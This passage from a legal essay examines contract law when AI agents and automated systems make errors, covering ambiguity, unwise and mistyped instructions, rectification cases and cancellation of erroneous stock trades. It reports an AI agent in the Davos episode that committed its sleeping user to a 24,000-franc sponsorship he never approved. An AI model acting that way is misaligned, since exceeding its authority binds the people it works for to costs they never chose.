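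Under these rules, an AI agent can leave a user worse off by resolving an ambiguity in her instructions. If she sends her ambiguous words straight to a seller who reads them differently, she may not be bound under *Falck*. But if her agent picks a meaning first and sends a clear order, the seller sees no ambiguity and the order will normally bind her, even if she meant something else. She also never learns that her instructions were ambiguous.

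### Unwise instructions and mistyped ones

In *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023), the customer's instructions were entirely clear. In 2018 fraudsters persuaded Fiona Philipp that she was helping an official investigation and protecting her savings. She told Barclays to send £700,000, in two payments, to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. Barclays telephoned to check that she wanted to go ahead, and she confirmed. She later argued that the bank should have noticed the signs of fraud and held the payments back.

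The UK Supreme Court rejected that argument. Lord Leggatt said a bank's basic duty is to carry out its customer's authorised payment instructions promptly, and it need not consider whether they are wise. Its duty of care covers how it interprets and carries out the instruction, and does not require it to question a decision the customer has actually made. The court let Philipp continue with a narrower claim that the bank had been too slow in trying to recover the money.

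Suppose a user tells her AI agent to put £5,000, most of her savings, into the shares of one small mining company. The instruction is clear and the money is hers. If the agent refuses, or buys a diversified fund without telling her, it replaces her decision with its own. By analogy with *Philipp*, it should buy the shares. Nothing in the case would stop it from mentioning the risk first.

Suppose a café owner who buys 20 kilograms of flour every week types "2000". Her instruction is as clear as Philipp's, but the reason for obeying an unwise instruction is that the customer has made a decision, and the café owner never decided to buy two tonnes of flour. Someone who placed the order would be reading *Philipp* too literally. Philipp meant to give the instruction she gave and was mistaken about the world, rather like the racehorse trainer who meant to buy those oats, whereas the café owner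 is mistaken about the content of her own instruction.

*Philipp* gives some support for treating the café owner differently. The court accepted that a bank must make inquiries before paying if it has reasonable grounds to believe that someone acting for the customer, such as a dishonest director, is trying to defraud the customer. It based this rule on authority, because the instruction may not be the customer's own. A figure a hundred times the usual one raises a similar doubt. The analogy is imperfect, because the café owner typed the figure herself and the judges were not considering slips. An agent with no record of earlier orders could reasonably accept "2000", but accepting it would be hard to justify for an agent with two years of invoices for 20 kilograms.

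Asking for confirmation can catch a slip in an instruction but may miss a false belief behind it. If the café's agent asks, "Order 2,000 kg of flour?", the owner will probably notice the extra zeros. When Barclays telephoned Philipp, she confirmed the payments because she still believed the story that had led her to make them.

### The right to undo a typing error

If the order has already gone out, two legal texts let people undo some slips even though the other side had no reason to notice them. Under section 10(2) of UETA, an individual who makes an error while dealing with another person's automated system can escape its effect if the system gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. Once she learns of the error she must also meet three conditions:

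- She promptly tells the other side about the error and that she did not intend to be bound.
- She takes reasonable steps to return what she received, or destroys it if the other side asks.
- She has not used it or gained any benefit from it.

A seller cannot remove this right by contract, but it can avoid the rule by adding a page where the customer reviews the order before sending it.

Article 14 of the United Nations convention on electronic communications, adopted in 2005, gives a similar right, but it applies to contracts between parties in different countries and excludes consumer purchases. An employer can use the right when an employee makes the slip, but must notify the other side as soon as possible and must not have received any material benefit from the goods or services.

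Article 14 allows the employer to withdraw the part of the message that contains the error, but not to replace it. If an employee orders ten desks and accidentally adds a hundred lamps, the employer may be able to withdraw the lamps and keep the desks. If she types 100 desks when she meant ten, withdrawing the "100" leaves an order with no quantity, so there is probably no contract, and the employer must place a new order if it still wants ten.

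Neither text covers most of the errors involving the user's own AI agent. In the table, the buyer wanted ten and had no chance to review the order.

| What happened | UETA section 10(2) | Convention article 14 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She types 100 on the seller's website | Can undo | Can withdraw, if it is a cross-border business order |
| She types 100 to the seller's own AI assistant | Can undo | Can withdraw, on the same condition |
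| She types 100 to her own AI agent, which orders 100 | Probably no right | No right |
| She types 10 to her own AI agent, which orders 100 | No right | No right |

Several commentators read section 10 more generously. Stern and Greenwood apply it to an AI agent that buys a hundred self-heating mugs instead of one, and write that the user can reverse the purchase if the agent gave her no means to prevent or correct the error. The Future of Privacy Forum takes a similar view, and adds that this is true "even if the user made the error". But the section covers only errors that an individual made, so a user who typed the right number has no claim under it. The user must also have been dealing with "the electronic agent of another person", and must notify the person who supplied the goods and return them to that person. These requirements fit a shop much better than the provider of the user's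 own agent.

The generous reading is more plausible when the same software serves both sides. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that OpenAI has built a checkout into its chatbot, so people can buy from a shop without visiting its website. If the shop relies on that checkout to take orders, the checkout may count as the shop's electronic agent as well. A customer who types 100 by mistake and gets no chance to review the order might then have a right against the shop.

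A review page causes a further problem when an AI agent clicks through it. If the shop's page shows "100 mugs" and the agent approves it, the user sees nothing. The section's test is whether the shop's system provided an opportunity to correct the error, so the shop would probably be safe even though no human had that opportunity. Stern and Greenwood advise providers to show users the order themselves before it becomes final. They argue that a user who could have corrected an error and did not has arguably adopted the purchase. This is good advice even if their reading of the statute is too wide, but it also benefits the provider, because a tired user who approves her fortieth prompt of the day gives up an argument she might otherwise have had.

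Section 10(1) gets less attention and may be more useful between businesses, because it covers changes and errors in transmission whether or not a person made them. It applies if the parties agreed on a security procedure for detecting errors. Suppose a factory and its supplier agree that the supplier's system will send every order back to be matched against the original. The factory's AI agent orders 50 valves, the order arrives as 500, and the supplier's system skips the check. If the check would have caught the error, the factory, which followed the procedure, can avoid the order. The check resembles the repeated telegram, except that nobody pays extra for it and the party who skips it bears the loss.

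When neither part of section 10 applies, the user with a hundred mugs has to rely on the law of mistake. Her order could easily pass for office gifts, so the seller would have little reason to suspect an error. Her best chance is probably to cancel before the seller ships the mugs.

### A sponsorship agreed overnight

In March 2026 *The New York Times* reported that Sebastian Heyneman had asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent contacted people connected with the event, negotiated with a Swiss businessman and accepted a corporate sponsorship deal priced at 24,000 Swiss francs, or roughly $31,000. Heyneman said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. *Acting with AI* (Yao 2026) uses the episode to test a theory of liability.

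No court considered whether he owed the 24,000 francs. The statutory rights would not have helped him, since he made no typing error and the agent was negotiating with a person. *Henkel* would not have helped him either, because he let the agent choose the wording instead of giving it a message to copy.

His instruction was loose, but it is hard to read as permission to spend a five-figure sum. An agent asked to arrange meetings might have implied authority to pay a small booking fee. If sponsorship seemed the only way in, the agent had reason to ask him first, and it could have waited until he woke up unless the offer would have lapsed by morning. The agent therefore went beyond its instructions, however one reads them.

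But the businessman did not know those instructions. If the messages appeared to come from Heyneman and the price was normal for a sponsorship, he had no reason to suspect a mistake, and the objective test and Emery's rule would both favour him. Heyneman would have been in a much better position if the agent had written that it was an AI system and that any payment needed Heyneman's approval, because the businessman would then have known that the deal was not final.

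Yao focuses mainly on the claim between the user and the companies behind the agent. He would have the court review the agent's log and ask four questions about the step that caused the harm. Did a person set the overall goal? Does a chain of smaller goals or actions connect that goal to the step? Was the step within the agent's permissions? Did it cross a high-risk boundary, such as a legal commitment, without confirmation? In the Davos case, the user set the goal and the sponsorship was a means towards it, so Yao treats the sponsorship as an unauthorised means to an authorised end. If the agent had dropped Davos and pursued a goal of its own, a different rule would make the developer strictly liable.

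Yao analyses the Davos case using the law on independent contractors. A client who sets a contractor's goal but leaves the methods to the contractor is generally not liable for harm those methods cause. Heyneman likewise set the goal, and the agent chose the methods. Yao concludes that the agent's developer, deployer or tool supplier may be liable if they let it agree to payments without a spending cap or a confirmation step. If Heyneman had knowingly given the agent general authority to make contracts, his own negligence could reduce his claim. Yao also notes that a California statute, AB 316, prevents companies that develop or use an AI system from arguing in their defence that it acted autonomously.

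The comparison with contractors works for some harms but not very well for this one. If a roofer drops a tile on a passer-by, the rule protects the homeowner, and the passer-by can sue the roofer. Whether a contract that someone makes in the homeowner's name binds the homeowner depends instead on that person's authority and on what the other side could reasonably believe. So even if Yao is right about the developer, Heyneman might still have had to pay the organisers the sponsorship and then recover the money from the developer.

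That second claim is difficult in tort because American courts often refuse to award damages for negligence or a defective product when the loss is purely financial, as Heyneman's was, and limit the parties to claims under their contract. Yao acknowledges that nobody has tested the framework against decided cases. The framework also depends on a log that the developer or deployer usually controls, so Yao would let courts draw conclusions against a company whose records are missing or selective.

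If the user can't recover in tort and must rely on the contract with the provider, the result may depend on the provider's disclaimer. A court that followed Emery would not let the provider disclaim liability for its own negligence, while one that followed the US Supreme Court's telegraph cases might award Heyneman only a refund of his subscription.

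## A security deed that said too much: correcting a written contract

Sometimes two parties agree on a deal and then sign a document with different terms. A court can rewrite the document to match what they agreed, and the contract continues on the corrected terms. English lawyers call this rectification, and American lawyers call it reformation. AI agents could need it often if they negotiate in short messages and then generate a formal contract, because they can introduce errors when generating the contract. *Contractual Deepfakes* (Mik, 2026) points out that a document can look like a contract without recording anyone's agreement. Its account of what language models cannot do is out of date, but rectification depends on the same distinction between an agreement and the document that records it.

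### A missing document and two replacements

A private equity firm bought the Four Seasons care-home group in 2012, partly with borrowed money. The group's parent company, FSHC, had to give the lenders security over a loan it had made to another company in the group, so they could claim that loan if the group did not pay its debts. In 2016 nobody could find the document that gave the lenders this security.

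Instead of drafting a new security agreement, FSHC's lawyers prepared two short deeds by which FSHC joined existing ones. They thought Barclays, which held the security on the lenders' behalf, would be more comfortable with wording it had already signed. The existing agreements also made FSHC guarantee the group's debts and stopped it from holding shares unless it pledged them to the lenders. FSHC received nothing in return for the guarantee, which by its own estimate could be worth hundreds of millions of pounds.

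Neither side noticed the extra obligations before signing. FSHC's lawyers found them about three months later, during talks on restructuring the debt. A hedge fund that held most of the debt stood to gain if the deeds stayed unchanged.

In the High Court's *FSHC Group Holdings v Barclays Bank plc* (2018), Henry Carr J ordered the correction. The two sides' emails and calls had dealt only with replacing the missing security, and the Barclays employee who signed the deeds accepted in cross-examination that this was their only purpose. Nobody had mentioned a guarantee. The judge treated this as convincing proof that neither side intended one, because they would have discussed such a large change at length.

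### What a party has to prove

The Court of Appeal upheld the correction in 2019, in *FSHC v GLAS Trust* (GLAS had replaced Barclays). Shaw-Mellors, in *Rectifying Rectification*, explains that the test depends on whether the parties had a binding contract before they signed the document. If they did, the court uses the ordinary objective test to work out what that contract meant, then corrects the document to match.

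FSHC and Barclays had no earlier binding contract about the deeds. Without one, the party who wants the correction must show that both sides had the same actual intention on the point and still had it when they signed, and that the document mistakenly failed to record it. The two sides must also have given an "outward expression of accord", meaning that they communicated enough for each to understand that the other shared its intention. That understanding can be so obvious that nobody mentions it, as it was between FSHC and Barclays.

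FSHC only had to prove all this on the balance of probabilities, as in any civil case. But a signed document is good evidence of what the parties meant, so a court needs strong evidence to depart from it.

The mistake must also concern what the document does, rather than whether the deal was wise. Barclays argued that FSHC had meant to accept every term but had forgotten that it owned valuable assets the lenders could now reach. Henry Carr J rejected this on the facts, but said that such a mistake could not have led to rectification. This distinction resembles the one between mistakes about terms and mistaken reasons for agreeing to them. FSHC's lawyers had carelessly failed to read the agreements, but that did not prevent the correction.

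### Why the judges looked at actual intentions

Ten years earlier, the House of Lords had suggested a different test in *Chartbrook v Persimmon* (2009). Chartbrook owned land that Persimmon was developing, and their contract contained a formula for an extra payment. Chartbrook calculated £4,484,862 and Persimmon £897,051. The trial judge found that Chartbrook had believed the higher figure was correct, so the two sides had not made the same mistake. Persimmon argued that the contract could still be corrected if a reasonable observer of the negotiations would have thought the parties had agreed on the lower figure. Lord Hoffmann accepted the argument, but his remarks did not bind later courts because Persimmon had already won on the interpretation of the formula.

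In *Daventry District Council v Daventry & District Housing* (2011), both sides accepted Lord Hoffmann's test, and the Court of Appeal applied it despite some judges' reservations. The court corrected the contract to make the housing company responsible for a £2.4 million pension deficit, although the company's negotiator had never intended it to pay. Etherton, one of the judges, said in a 2015 lecture, *Contract formation and the fog of rectification*, that uncertainty and complexity marred this area of law and that the Supreme Court needed to look at it.

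In *FSHC*, Leggatt LJ rejected Lord Hoffmann's objective test for cases without an earlier binding contract. Suppose a buyer reads a contract carefully, understands it correctly and signs it. Under that test, the buyer could be bound by different terms because of how an observer would have read some earlier emails. The emails were less formal and less carefully drafted than the contract, and neither side meant them to be binding. In Leggatt LJ's view, correction in such a case rests on good faith, because it is unfair to enforce words that both sides know neither of them intended. That reason doesn't apply if one of them did intend the words.

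Lord Hoffmann thought it anomalous to use one test for binding agreements and another for non-binding ones. Leggatt LJ replied that the two situations involve different principles, because a court that corrects a document to match a binding contract is making the parties keep their promise. His answer is convincing, though the Supreme Court could still choose a single test.

The need for an outward accord is harder to defend. If two parties privately intended the same thing but signed something else, it seems odd that one of them can enforce a term neither wanted. Some scholars regard that as two-faced. Leggatt LJ reasoned that rectification creates new rights and duties, which should come from an agreement rather than from private thoughts that happen to match.

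### The tenant who noticed the gap

Shaw-Mellors points out a further difficulty with the test of actual intention. Two parties may share an understanding until one side's lawyer notices that the draft means something else. If that side signs without saying so, the parties no longer share an intention. A claim based on common mistake then fails, and the other side needs a rule for one-sided mistakes.

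The Court of Appeal case *Bates (Thomas) and Son Ltd v Wyndham's (Lingerie) Ltd* (1980) concerned a new 14-year lease of a factory in Essex. The landlord and the tenant, a lingerie company, agreed on a rent of £2,350 a year for the first five years, with rent reviews after the fifth and tenth. The renewal clauses in their earlier leases had sent any disagreement over rent to an arbitrator. The landlord's managing director had the new lease prepared in his own office. It set the later rents at whatever the parties "shall have agreed", with no procedure if they did not agree. The tenant's director noticed the omission and did not mention it. The court added an arbitration clause, according to isurv's *Thomas Bates & Son Ltd v Wyndhams (Lingerie) Ltd*.

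Buckley LJ required four things:

- One party wrongly believed that the document contained a certain term, or that it did not contain one.
- The other party knew about the error and knew that it was a mistake.
- The other party failed to point it out.
- The mistake was likely to benefit the party who stayed silent. (Eveleigh LJ thought it was enough if the mistake would harm the other one.)

The tenant behaved rather like Hartog with the hare skins, but had to accept the lease that the landlord thought it was signing, whereas the sellers in *Hartog* escaped the sale.

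Courts demand good proof that the silent party knew of the other's mistake, because correction can bind the silent party to a document it never meant to sign. *George Wimpey v VI Construction* was a dispute over the formula for a further payment on a land sale. *Rectification for Unilateral Mistake*, a comment on the case, says that a claimant will find it especially hard to prove its own mistake when its negotiator did not make the final decision. This problem could be common at firms where AI agents negotiate contracts and managers sign them.

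Sending the other side a marked-up draft may not be enough to avoid the rule. *Tracking changes & auto-correct* (Cox and Petrenko, 2018) discusses a landlord that had agreed the rent terms with a tenant and later sent a version of the lease with tracked changes. The court still corrected the signed lease for common mistake or, alternatively, unilateral mistake. An AI agent reopening an agreed term should therefore say so in a message.

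In the United States, section 155 of the Restatement allows a court to reform a document that fails to express the parties' agreement because both were mistaken about its contents or effect. The earlier agreement need not have been binding. This rule is close to the one in *FSHC*, but American courts generally require "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than the English one. Section 155 does not cover the silent tenant in *Bates*. But section 161 treats silence as a false statement when a person knows that speaking up would correct the other side's mistake about a document, and section 166 allows reformation for fraudulent misrepresentation. Such a tenant would probably lose in both countries.

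### Slips that a court can correct by interpretation

A court can correct some obvious errors just by reading the contract sensibly. It must be clear both that the wording is wrong and what the parties meant. In *Littman v Aspen Oil* (2005), a lease let either side end it early, but said that if the landlord gave notice, the tenant must have paid its rent and kept its other promises. Read literally, a tenant could have blocked the landlord's notice by not paying. The judges read "landlord" as "tenant", and according to Maitland Chambers' *Littman & Anor v Aspen Oil (Broking) Ltd* (2005), they thought any draftsman could make such a slip.

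Interpretation is simpler than rectification because nobody has to prove what the parties were thinking. But English courts do not use the parties' negotiations to interpret a contract, so an error that only the negotiations reveal has to be corrected by rectification, where they are usually the main evidence.

Neither method helps a party whose negotiators agreed on the wrong terms. In *Westfield Park Limited v Harworth Estates Investments Limited* (Court of Appeal, 2025), the parties had cut the price of a holiday park from £3 million to £2.6 million because of restrictions around two old mineshafts. The buyer would pay up to £400,000 more if the Coal Authority reduced the "zone of influence" around the shafts. The authority later said that caravans could stand in most of the zone, but the zone had not shrunk.

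The trial judge read the contract as requiring the payment because the parties cared about where caravans could go. The buyer won on appeal, and the law firm Stephenson Harwood concludes that "only the exact trigger will do". The seller had claimed rectification as an alternative, but the trial judge pointed out that the solicitors' emails described the same trigger as the contract, so they were not evidence that the parties had agreed on a different one.

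### Two AI agents and a thousand saddles

Suppose a bicycle factory and a saddle maker let their AI agents negotiate a one-year supply contract. The agents agree on 1,000 saddles a quarter at £15 each, or £60,000 for the year. The saddle maker's agent then generates the contract but writes 1,000 a month, or £180,000 for the year. A manager at each firm signs it. When a second thousand saddles arrive in February, the factory complains, and the saddle maker relies on the written terms.

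| What the evidence shows | Likely result in England |
| --- | --- |
| The agents' messages had already made a binding contract for 1,000 a quarter | Correction to 1,000 a quarter |
| The deal was not binding until signature, but both managers had approved 1,000 a quarter | Correction to 1,000 a quarter |
| The saddle maker's manager honestly intended 1,000 a month | No correction |
| The saddle maker's manager saw the error, realised it was a mistake and kept quiet | Correction to 1,000 a quarter |
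| Neither manager had thought about the quantity | Uncertain |

The factory's easiest claim is that the messages formed a contract. The objective test then applies, and the court can compare the two texts without asking what either manager believed. The messages would need to have settled all the important terms and not left the deal open until signature. A line such as "subject to signed contract" would probably defeat this claim.

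If the deal was still open, the factory has to prove what both managers actually intended, and it can start with their instructions to their agents. If the factory's manager had told her agent to buy about 4,000 saddles a year and the saddle maker's manager had told his to sell about 1,000 a quarter, each had the right figure in mind. But private instructions show only that the managers' intentions matched. The outward accord would have to come from the agents' messages, and each manager must have understood that the other firm agreed.

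If each manager approved a summary before signing, those summaries could fill that gap. If both read "Agreed with the other side: 1,000 a quarter", they would show what each manager intended and what each thought the other had accepted. A summary that the manager never opened is much weaker evidence. If the saddle maker's summary gave the figure as 1,000 a month and its manager believed it, the two firms did not share an intention, and the contract would normally stand as written.

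The log could also make the absence of a proposal more informative than it was in *FSHC*. In that case, nobody made a note at the time of an important eight-minute call between the lawyers, and they later remembered it differently. One of FSHC's lawyers wrote notes of calls after discovering the mistake, but the judge gave them no weight. A complete message log avoids both problems. If it contains no proposal to triple the quantity, the factory can argue that nobody intended the change. The argument is weaker if the agents could also communicate through a channel that kept no record.

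Language models' predictions might provide another kind of evidence. In the experiments in *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026), models saw real contracts with one negotiated term hidden and predicted it correctly 88% of the time, compared with 59% for experienced lawyers. The models' accuracy fell to about 60% when the parties had chosen an unusual term. The method is meant for terms a contract leaves out, but it could also show that 1,000 a month fits badly with, say, the delivery schedule. That might support a correction by interpretation. It would add less to a rectification claim, which depends on what these two firms intended rather than what similar firms usually agree.

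### If neither manager had any intention

Suppose instead that each manager told an AI agent to "get a good deal on saddles" and signed the contract without reading it or a summary. FSHC addressed a similar situation when it argued that if Barclays had no intention of its own about the deeds, the court should use FSHC's. Henry Carr J did not need to decide the point, but he would have rejected the argument because there is no common mistake to correct without a shared intention.

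The factory might have a stronger argument under *Hawksford Trustees v Stella Global*, an earlier case that he discussed. The trustees who signed that contract had given no thought to the disputed term. They had left the negotiations to a Mr Begg, and the Court of Appeal held that they intended the document to give effect to what he had agreed. By the same reasoning, both managers meant to sign whatever their agents had agreed, which was 1,000 a quarter.

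But Begg was a person, and the trustees could share Begg's mistaken belief. If an AI agent is only a tool, as DeMott argues, it may have no intention for its user to adopt. The saddle maker could also argue that people who sign without reading intend to be bound by the document in front of them. The factory could answer that the managers' own intention is enough, since each used an agent to settle the terms and signed because the agent had done so. The factory's view seems better, since otherwise the managers who relied most on their agents would be least able to correct a copying error. No English court has yet decided the point, so a firm would be safer if its agent's messages formed a binding contract.

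The two firms could also agree in advance that a short list of the main terms, which both agents confirm, prevails over the generated contract. They could have separate software compare the list with the contract before anyone signs.

### When correction is better than cancellation

Correction suits parties who did reach a deal and have begun to perform it. By February the factory has fitted some of the saddles to bicycles and may have sold them. If the contract were cancelled, the factory would have to return or pay for those saddles and find a new supplier. If it is corrected, the factory keeps the first thousand and can perhaps count the second towards the next quarter, and the saddle maker keeps the £60,000 of business it had agreed to. Correction had the same advantage in *Weeds v Blaney*, where a seller's solicitors had included too much land in a sale. According to Estates Gazette's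 *Weeds v Blaney and another*, the Court of Appeal held that rectification was the right remedy, so the buyer lost only the extra land.

Cancelling a contract is fairer than correcting it when the parties never agreed on the same deal. Suppose the saddle maker had offered £15 a saddle only because its manager expected to sell 12,000 a year, and the firm would have charged £19 each for 4,000. Correcting the quantity alone would force it to sell a small order at the bulk price. Letting the firms negotiate again would be better, although English law would not allow the factory to cancel if the saddle maker had no reason to know of the factory's mistake.

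Correcting a contract can also be unfair to outsiders. If a bank has lent money against the saddle maker's expected £180,000 in sales, reducing that figure to £60,000 could harm the bank, which never saw the agents' messages. Section 155 bars reformation to the extent that it would unfairly affect third parties' rights, and English courts protect people who bought an interest in good faith without knowing of the mistake. The factory should therefore raise the error as soon as it notices, before anyone else relies on the contract.

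## A share sold for one yen: fat-finger trades and the power to cancel them

On 8 December 2005, shares in J-Com, a Japanese staffing company, began trading on the Tokyo Stock Exchange after an offering at 610,000 yen each. According to Nikkei's *Flubbed Sell Order Sends J-Com Shares On Roller-Coaster Ride* (2005), there were bids but no sellers at first, so the bids crept up. A clerk at the broker Mizuho Securities then tried to sell one share at 610,000 yen, but swapped the two numbers and sent the exchange an order to sell 610,000 shares at one yen.

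Traders use "fat-finger error" for slips like this in entering an order or payment. Euromoney's *Japan* points out that the order was for more J-Com shares than existed. Mizuho noticed within minutes and tried to withdraw it, but a fault in the exchange's software blocked the cancellation. Mizuho ended up selling far more shares than it could deliver, and had to pay 912,000 yen a share, about one and a half times the offering price, to get out of the position. InvestmentNews' *$121M award for botched transaction rocks Tokyo exchange* (2009) puts Mizuho's loss at 40.7 billion yen.

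The law of mistake would have been a poor way to sort out these trades, because a court would have had to separate the buyers trade by trade. Tokyo limits how far a share's price can move in a day, so nobody bought J-Com at one yen, and buyers could not tell from the price that there was a mistake, as they could with the laser printers at S$66. The main clue was the size of the order. Some buyers had been bidding since the opening, before Mizuho's order arrived, so they could not have been taking advantage of the mistake. A professional who saw the order and then bought thousands of shares was much more like Hartog, the buyer of the hare skins.

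### Ten years of litigation

In October 2006, Mizuho instead sued the exchange for 41.5 billion yen. The Japan Times (2006) called this the first time a broker had sued the exchange's operator over share trading. In December 2009, the Tokyo District Court held that the exchange was more to blame than Mizuho and awarded Mizuho about 10.7 billion yen, according to The Japan Times (2009). Two weeks later, the exchange paid 13.2 billion yen, including charges for late payment, according to Mondo Visione's *Notice Regarding Judgment in Litigation Against Tokyo Stock Exchange, Inc* (2013).

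Both sides appealed, and the Tokyo High Court upheld the award in July 2013. The presiding judge said the exchange was "responsible for failing to suspend overall stock trading promptly" (The Japan Times, *TSE 11 billion fine to Mizuho upheld*, 2013). In September 2015, almost ten years after the clerk's error, the Supreme Court rejected both sides' further appeals (Mizuho Securities, *The Conclusion of our lawsuit against Tokyo Stock Exchange, Inc*, 2015).

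The award was only about 26% of Mizuho's loss, which seems low if the exchange was more to blame. The High Court's reason may explain this. If the exchange's fault was that it did not halt trading soon enough, it would be responsible only for losses after it should have done so. Mizuho would bear all of the earlier loss, and part of the later loss because its own clerk had made the original error. Ayer, the lumber dealer, recovered his full loss from Western Union because he had written his telegram correctly.

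### Why exchanges use fixed percentages

Buyers and sellers on an exchange do not normally know who is on the other side, and one order can trade with thousands of others in a second. Many of those traders resell at once, or hedge by making a second trade that offsets the risk of the first. If a court later decided that the first trade was void because the buyer knew of a mistake, people who had relied on it in later trades could suffer too.

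Exchanges therefore include a power to cancel trades in their rules, and members accept those rules when they join. The usual test is how far the trade's price was from the market price. It doesn't matter what the buyer knew or how careless the seller was, and an exchange can cancel a trade without finding that anybody made a mistake.

A power like this creates its own uncertainty if the exchange chooses the percentage afterwards. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, the prices of many American shares collapsed and recovered very quickly. The exchanges then cancelled trades at prices 60% or more away from the earlier ones. Their rules set thresholds of 3% to 10% for most trades in normal hours but let them pick a higher figure, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; BATS Exchange, Inc.; NASDAQ OMX BX, Inc* (2010). (The SEC is the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates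 American share markets.)

Suppose an investor owned shares that had been worth $40 each before the crash. If she sold 1,000 of them at $16, the exchanges cancelled the sale and she kept her shares, but if she sold them at $17, the sale stood and she was $23,000 worse off. She could not have known the cutoff that day, because no published rule set it. BATS, one of the exchanges, said that agreeing on the cutoff percentage had delayed the announcement of which trades would stand.

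In September 2010 the SEC approved rules that removed much of this discretion. One firm had argued for general principles instead of numbers, particularly for shares that seldom trade or after important news. Principles would probably produce fairer results in unusual cases, but traders would again have to wait for somebody's judgement to know what they owned.

Another commenter wanted the exchanges to prevent bad trades rather than cancel them, and this is largely what happened. In 2011 the exchanges filed a plan called "limit up-limit down", which sets a price band around each share's recent price. Trading venues must have procedures designed to prevent trades outside the band.

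### FINRA's rule today

FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokers, covers erroneous off-exchange trades in exchange-listed shares in its rule *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities*. An executive vice president or another designated officer decides whether to cancel the trade. The officer should generally act within 30 minutes of learning of it or, in extraordinary circumstances, by the start of trading the next day. The losing party can usually appeal, but not if FINRA made the ruling together with other self-regulatory bodies.

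During normal market hours, from 9.30 am to 4 pm Eastern Time, officers seldom need this power. A trade inside the price band stands, with a few exceptions such as trades made after the exchange has halted the share. Texas Stock Exchange's *Clearly Erroneous Execution Rules* (2026) confirms that the exchanges follow the same approach. The thresholds therefore matter most in the evening and early morning. Each threshold is a distance from a reference price, normally the last sale before the disputed one.

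| Reference price or event | Outside normal hours | Normal hours, for shares without price bands |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to $25 | 20% | 10% |
| Above $25 and up to $50 | 10% | 5% |
| Above $50 | 6% | 3% |
| 5 to 19 securities within five minutes | 10% | 10% |
| 20 or more securities within five minutes | 30% | 30% |

Suppose a pension fund's AI agent is selling 1,000 shares at 6 pm. The last sale was at $40, but the agent enters $35 by mistake and a dealer buys the shares. That is 12.5% below the reference price, which exceeds the 10% threshold, so the trade is clearly erroneous. If the officer learns of it at 6.10 pm, the fund should normally have an answer by 6.40 pm. Neither the fund nor the dealer has to prove what the dealer was thinking.

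If the agent had entered $36, the trade would be exactly 10% away and the officer could still cancel it. At $36.01 it would stand, and the fund would lose $3,990. The officer may also let a trade stand when the price is 10% or more away, because the rule allows other factors to count when fewer than five securities are involved. If the company had announced terrible results at 5.45 pm, $35 might be a sensible price and the officer could let the trade stand.

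FINRA last amended the rule in October 2022, and major American exchanges are now due to start overnight trading late on Sunday 6 December 2026, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). In *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), the SEC approved temporary price bands for the hours from 9 pm to 4 am. Each band runs from 20% below the lower of two prices, the official close and the last sale as of 7.45 pm, to 20% above the higher, with a minimum distance of $3 for shares that closed at $1 or more.

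If a share closes at $40 and trades at $42 at 7.45 pm, its overnight band runs from $32 to $50.40. Suppose the fund's agent sells at $35 at 10 pm, away from an exchange, when the last sale was still $42. The band allows this trade, but the price is almost 17% below the reference price, so FINRA could cancel it under the 10% threshold. Nasdaq also plans to apply its own rules on erroneous trades overnight, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC* (2026). A trader who buys inside the band at midday can generally rely on the trade, but at night may have to wait to find out whether it stands.

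### Changing the price instead

Cancelling a trade can hurt someone who did nothing wrong. Suppose the dealer who bought the fund's 1,000 shares at $35 resold them elsewhere at $39 a minute later. If FINRA cancels only the purchase, the dealer owes 1,000 shares it does not have. If the price opens at $45 the next morning, replacing them costs $6,000 more than the dealer received.

For this reason, four of the commenters who wrote to the SEC in 2010 wanted exchanges to correct the price of erroneous trades and let them stand. If the officer changed the dealer's price from $35 to $40, the dealer would lose $1,000 on its two trades but would have no shares to replace. The officer could instead move the price only to the 10% threshold, $36. The dealer would then make $3,000 and the fund would lose $4,000, which would give the fund some reason to be careful.

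Options exchanges often adjust prices in this way. An option is a right to buy or sell something, such as a share, at a set price. Dealers usually hedge an options trade immediately, so cancelling the trade can leave them with a risky position. An exchange can also use the price of the underlying share to estimate what the option should have cost, which gives it a basis for the adjustment.

Unlike rectification, adjustment imposes a price that the buyer never accepted. A professional dealer can usually tolerate that, but a private investor who bid $35 a share may not have the money to pay $40. Options exchanges therefore generally cancel the trade if the new price would go beyond a private customer's limit.

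### Knight Capital's four million trades

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million through a software error, and most of the trades stood. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had installed new code on seven of eight servers and missed the last one, which still contained an old function called Power Peg. Knight had reused Power Peg's on-switch for the new code, so orders that reached the eighth server started the old function.

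Power Peg was meant to stop sending orders to the market once it had filled a customer's order. Years earlier, Knight had moved the code that kept count and had not tested Power Peg again, so the server kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders turned into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight held billions of dollars of unwanted shares.

The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, and only at prices 30% or more away from that morning's opening price, according to its notice in NPR's *Sharp swings in stocks renew concerns about computer trading* (2012). For one of the six, Wizzard Software, Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital trading malfunction spooks trading on New York Stock Exchange* gives a cut-off of $4.68, which implies an opening price of $3.60. Anyone who sold the stock to Knight Capital at $4.67 therefore kept the money.

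Knight's mistake was about quantity, which didn't matter under the test for cancelling trades because that test was based on price. A firm that buys millions of shares at prices 4% too high can lose a large sum even if no single trade's price looks wrong. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading, but even a 25% move was below the threshold for cancellation.

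Knight also faced a higher threshold because its mistake affected so many stocks. The threshold was 30% for events that affected at least 20 stocks, compared with the ordinary 3% to 10% for events that affected only a few. FINRA justifies its own 30% threshold on the ground that the market may need immediate finality when so many trades are in doubt. Although it seems odd to protect a firm less when its mistake is bigger, that is a good reason from the point of view of the thousands of people who traded with Knight, most of whom couldn't have known that its software was broken.

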